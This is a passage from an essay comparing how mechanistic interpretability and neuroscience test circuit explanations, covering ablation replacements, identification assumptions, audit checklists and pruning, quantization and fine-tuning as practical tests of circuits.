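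*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites two 2024 studies to support the claim that many published circuits fail strict tests of sufficiency and necessity. Some circuits do badly even on the data used to find them. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* reports 59 scores on such data for edge attribution patching, a fast search method. Seventeen were below 0.3, and four were no better than a fully ablated network's. If a circuit with a score this low does worse on a new kind of sentence, the drop is not evidence about the network's mechanism, because the circuit didn't explain the original sentences either.

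### Replacing the missing input

The cortical column simulation and the circuit tests both isolate part of a larger system, which deprives the part of some of its usual input. In place of that input, the simulation injects current or a fluctuating conductance into each cell, and the circuit tests substitute other activations. Both may therefore be testing the part in an artificial setting.

The choice of replacement can decide the result. When Isbister and colleagues gave every neuron the same injection, either some populations became highly active while others stayed silent, or the whole network burst, so they had to fit the injection separately for each population. Later studies of the column also depend on such replacements. *The Role of Hub Neurons in Modulating Cortical Dynamics* describes simulations of the 2015 column with a noisy current set at the level that just makes a cell spike.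 In *Cortical cell assemblies and their underlying connectivity*, which uses the larger model, each neuron receives independent noise. Their findings about groups of neurons could depend partly on the noise.

In a transformer, the same circuit can appear to do opposite things. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), who present CircuitKIT in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for the components that make a small chat model refuse harmful requests. They measured refusal by how strongly the model preferred "No" to "Yes". Their circuit kept 256 of the model's 364 components.

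When the researchers replaced the signals from outside the circuit with signals from harmless requests, the circuit recovered 85 per cent of the normal difference between harmful and harmless requests. When they set the outside components to zero, the circuit leaned towards "Yes" on harmful requests, more strongly than the full model does on harmless ones. Either test alone would have led to the wrong conclusion about how the circuit behaves in other surroundings.

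Experiments on real brains can mislead in a similar way. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on a song region in zebra finches. Suddenly silencing the region disrupts singing at once, but after a permanent lesion the birds recover their song. The sudden silencing also disturbs other regions that receive input from this one, so it exaggerates the region's own role. An ablation in a transformer is always sudden. Later components may compensate immediately, but the weights do not adjust to the loss as a bird's brain can.

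The two fields also choose their replacements differently. The column's builders tuned the input until the firing rates were right, so the tuning could hide a fault in the wiring. Circuit researchers usually take averages, or activations from other prompts, without tuning them to improve the circuit's performance. Miller and colleagues also list random noise as an option, the nearest equivalent to the column's injected conductance. Leaving the replacement untuned makes a bad circuit less likely to pass the test, but it also raises the risk that a good circuit will fail.

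Circuit researchers can measure the damage by restoring some of the original signals, but nobody can reconnect the simulated column to the rest of a rat's brain. Its builders can only simulate more of the cortex, and even the full model lacks about two synapses for every one it includes.

### Differences in access

Isbister and colleagues modelled the cortex of two-week-old rats, but had to use some data from mice and adult rats. They also applied data from particular regions, such as the hind limb region, to the whole area. If the model's results differ from an experiment's, the cause may be an error in the model, biased recordings of firing rates, or the assumption that the animals are alike.

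Researchers know every weight in GPT-2 small exactly, and repeating an ablation on the same sentence gives the same result. Measurement noise limits how well any model can predict brain scans, but GPT-2 small has no such noise, so a circuit could in principle match it completely. If a circuit recovers 87 per cent of the logit difference, the remaining 13 per cent comes from a gap in the explanation or from the ablation, and researchers can investigate which.

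This makes it reasonable to hold circuit claims to stricter tests. Researchers can report the score for every sentence, compare the circuit with alternatives of the same size, and ablate it while the rest of the network keeps running. They can also look for the same mechanism at different stages of training or in larger networks. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which the algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training and scale while the components carrying it out changed. An explanation of the algorithm may therefore apply more widely than a list of heads.

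Good access does not guarantee a good experiment, and neuroscientists have sometimes learned a lot from very few interventions. Hu and colleagues describe a study of mice that had to wait before making a movement. During the wait, activity in a motor region on each side of the brain predicted the movement. The two sides might have sustained this activity independently or depended on each other.

When the experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity changed but soon recovered. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the wait ended. This suggests that either side can maintain the plan and help restore it in the other. Ablating every neuron one at a time could have missed this, because finding it required comparing the effects of silencing one side and silencing both.

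### Causal relevance and causal role

Hu and colleagues draw on such cases to propose five principles for inferring mechanisms. The most important one here distinguishes causal relevance from causal role. A component is causally relevant if changing it changes the behaviour. Its causal role is the operation it performs. An ablation can show that a component is causally relevant without showing what operation it performs.

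To test a role, they recommend that researchers first state the proposed operation and then predict what else should follow from it, including where and when an effect will appear, which later quantities will change and which will stay about the same. By this standard, ablating the name movers shows that those heads matter, but swapping names and positions is better evidence about a role because it tests what information the S-inhibition heads send to the name movers.

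Neuroscience is partly a cautionary example for interpretability. Researchers once treated cells that respond to faces as an explanation of how the brain represents objects. Lesion and electrical stimulation experiments later confirmed that these cells affect face perception, but did not establish what the cells compute. According to Hu and colleagues, research on artificial vision networks then followed a very similar path, as researchers first found units that respond to recognisable objects and later discovered that this selectivity is a poor guide to a unit's importance.

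### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, borrow a standard from economics instead. They want researchers who make causal claims to state their identification assumptions, the conditions that must hold for an experiment to support the claim. One assumption behind activation patching is that replacing an activation does not switch on a parallel pathway that is normally inactive. If it does, the change in output is real but is weak evidence about the usual mechanism.

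Under their proposal, a paper would first state whether its claim is causal and name the method that supports it. It would then list its assumptions in a numbered section, give a test or possible counterexample for each main assumption, and explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed. For the indirect-object circuit, the assumptions would include that the circuit contains every relevant pathway and that the logit difference measures the right thing. The proposal would also suit the cortical column, whose builders assume that independent noise can replace signals from the rest of the brain.

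To show the need for this rule, Lin and Liu examined ten interpretability papers. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as causal support without stating what the inference required, and another three partly did so. A further audit of 30 papers also found no such section. Between 19 and 26 of these papers used a score in place of the assumptions, depending on how the researchers settled disagreements between the two coders.

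The second audit adds less than its size suggests, because its coders read only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, and coders can't tell from these whether a paper has a section on assumptions. The smaller audit is more informative on that point, but only one person coded it and the sample was not random.

Lin and Liu are also too hard on Wang and colleagues when they say the team never engaged with the problem of parallel pathways. Wang and colleagues added the backup name movers to the circuit and reported that it still failed their strictest completeness test. The proposal is sensible, though, because readers could judge a circuit more easily if they did not have to work out its assumptions themselves.

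### An audit checklist and its trial

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a public platform where researchers would keep reviewing claims after publication. It cites two peer-reviewed studies that gave conflicting explanations of the same behaviour in a network. A third study found that both were partly right, but that differences in method had made them impossible to compare.

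Useful checks can also be overlooked in online discussions. One researcher tested the indirect-object circuit with causal scrubbing and reported in a forum comment that it recovered only a fraction of the original logit difference. The researcher was unsure how to interpret the numbers, so the comment does not refute the circuit, but it is relevant to anyone relying on the 87 per cent figure.

Lan and colleagues suggest guidelines that would fill several gaps in the comparison table. They ask researchers to use held-out and altered inputs, report failures as well as favourable examples, run null baselines and test claims with interventions. As a demonstration, they had a language model check a written explanation of a toy indirect-object circuit against a ten-point checklist. The explanation passed eight points and failed the other two because it included no tests of different random seeds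 or of different ways of breaking ties when removing components.

Catching these omissions is useful because tie-breaking can change which heads a circuit contains. But the language model was given only the explanation, not the network. It could check whether the author reported a null baseline, but not whether the baseline was adequate or the report was true. The trial also lacks a null baseline of its own, such as a well-written account of a meaningless circuit.

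An audit that reruns the experiments would be much stronger. Lan and colleagues illustrate such an audit with an invented study of a model that looks for signs of a heart attack in descriptions of patients. The auditors reproduce the main result, then measure the logit difference between "urgent" and "non-urgent" instead of the probability of the "urgent" label. Several supposedly important components turn out to have little or no effect, a problem that a checklist applied to the text alone could easily have missed.

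Barez and colleagues propose five broader criteria: faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and whether people can understand the explanation. They also ask researchers who build circuits from a cross-layer transcoder to test how well it matches the network, and those who build circuits from attention heads and MLP layers to test and explain what each one does.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) assesses four families of methods on whether they can be proved wrong, reproduced and used for prediction. None clearly meets all three criteria. Circuit discovery is not one of the four, so the result does not show how well it would meet them.

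### Practical use as a test

Researchers could also judge a circuit by whether it helps them change a network. Seth and colleagues tried this with pruning, which removes parts of a network to make it smaller. They used different methods to choose the least important 30 per cent of the attention heads and MLP blocks in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, removed them, and tested each pruned network on yes-or-no questions. The original network answered 75.5 per cent correctly.

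| Method for choosing what to remove | Type | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor | Estimated effect on the loss | 102.7% |
| IBCircuit | Circuit | 98.6% |
| EAP-GP | Circuit | 92.7% |
| EAP | Circuit | 86.6% |
| EAP-IG | Circuit | 57.1% |
| Random | Null baseline | 51.9% |
| CD-T | Circuit | 50.2% |
| Magnitude | Size of the weights | 50.1% |

The best circuit method did almost as well as the best standard method, while the worst did no better than random removal. (Keeping half the original accuracy means getting about 38 per cent of the answers right, which is worse than tossing a coin.) Across ten methods, circuits that were more faithful under patching tended to be worse guides to pruning, with a rank correlation of −0.78. This figure comes from one network, one task and one random seed, and the correlation changed sign on other tasks. Even so, a researcher can't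 assume that a more faithful circuit will be more useful.

The results were different for quantization, which saves memory by storing weights less precisely. Seth and colleagues used circuits to choose which components to keep at higher precision. Faithfulness under patching did not reliably predict how much accuracy the model kept, but faithfulness under zero ablation did, with a correlation of 0.73 across nine methods. They suggest that zero ablation more closely resembles the errors that quantization causes. If so, the best test of a circuit depends on how it will be used.

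Fine-tuning, or further training on a task, shows why such comparisons need a matched baseline. The researchers trained only the 30 per cent of components that a circuit method ranked highest. Training the components ranked highest by IBCircuit raised accuracy from 41.3 to 69.7 per cent, while training a random 30 per cent raised it to 66.7 per cent. Across 16 comparisons, the average difference between circuit and random choices was practically zero. Both kinds of restricted training also did less harm to the network's general language ability than training every weight, so the benefit came from limiting the training rather than from using the circuit to choose components.

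A practical test does not prove an explanation right or wrong. A noise-reduction chip can work well even if the brain separates voices differently, and a circuit might correctly describe how a network answers one kind of question but still be a poor guide to which parts of the network can be removed. Practical tests are most useful when the explanation predicts a specific benefit that a random set of parts of the same size would not bring.

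### Objections to borrowing from neuroscience

Neuroscience methods gave misleading results on a microprocessor that engineers fully understood, so interpretability researchers who adopt standards from neuroscience might repeat the same mistakes. This is a good reason not to copy particular analyses, such as naming a part after the task that is disrupted when it is removed, but a weaker reason to reject held-out experiments and null baselines, which help expose such mistakes.

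A more serious concern is that standards for brain models reflect how little experimenters can measure. Matching firing rates is a sensible early test when nobody can record every cell or cut only one set of connections. Interpretability researchers who relied mainly on a similar match between activations would give up the advantage of full access to the network. The rule against retuning lower-level parameters in the column simulation doesn't apply directly to circuits, because a circuit inherits its weights from the target network. The equivalent rule would be not to change which components belong to the circuit after seeing the test results.

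Some researchers see interpretability as engineering and care mainly about whether an explanation works. Lin and Liu reply that their rule applies only to causal claims, so it doesn't cover authors who merely describe a useful tool. Lan and colleagues add that someone still has to define what "works" means. The pruning and fine-tuning results support this last point, since the same kind of circuit could look useful or useless depending on the task and the baseline.

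Others worry that standards would come too early or discourage new methods. Lan and colleagues answer that the rules should be minimal and open to revision. Lin and Liu accept that authors might fill in a required section without much thought. A shared contest based only on faithfulness could also reward circuits that reproduce a network's output without establishing how the network computes it. Neuroscience offers some evidence for this concern, since the best entries in the single-neuron competition were simple models without detailed ion channels.
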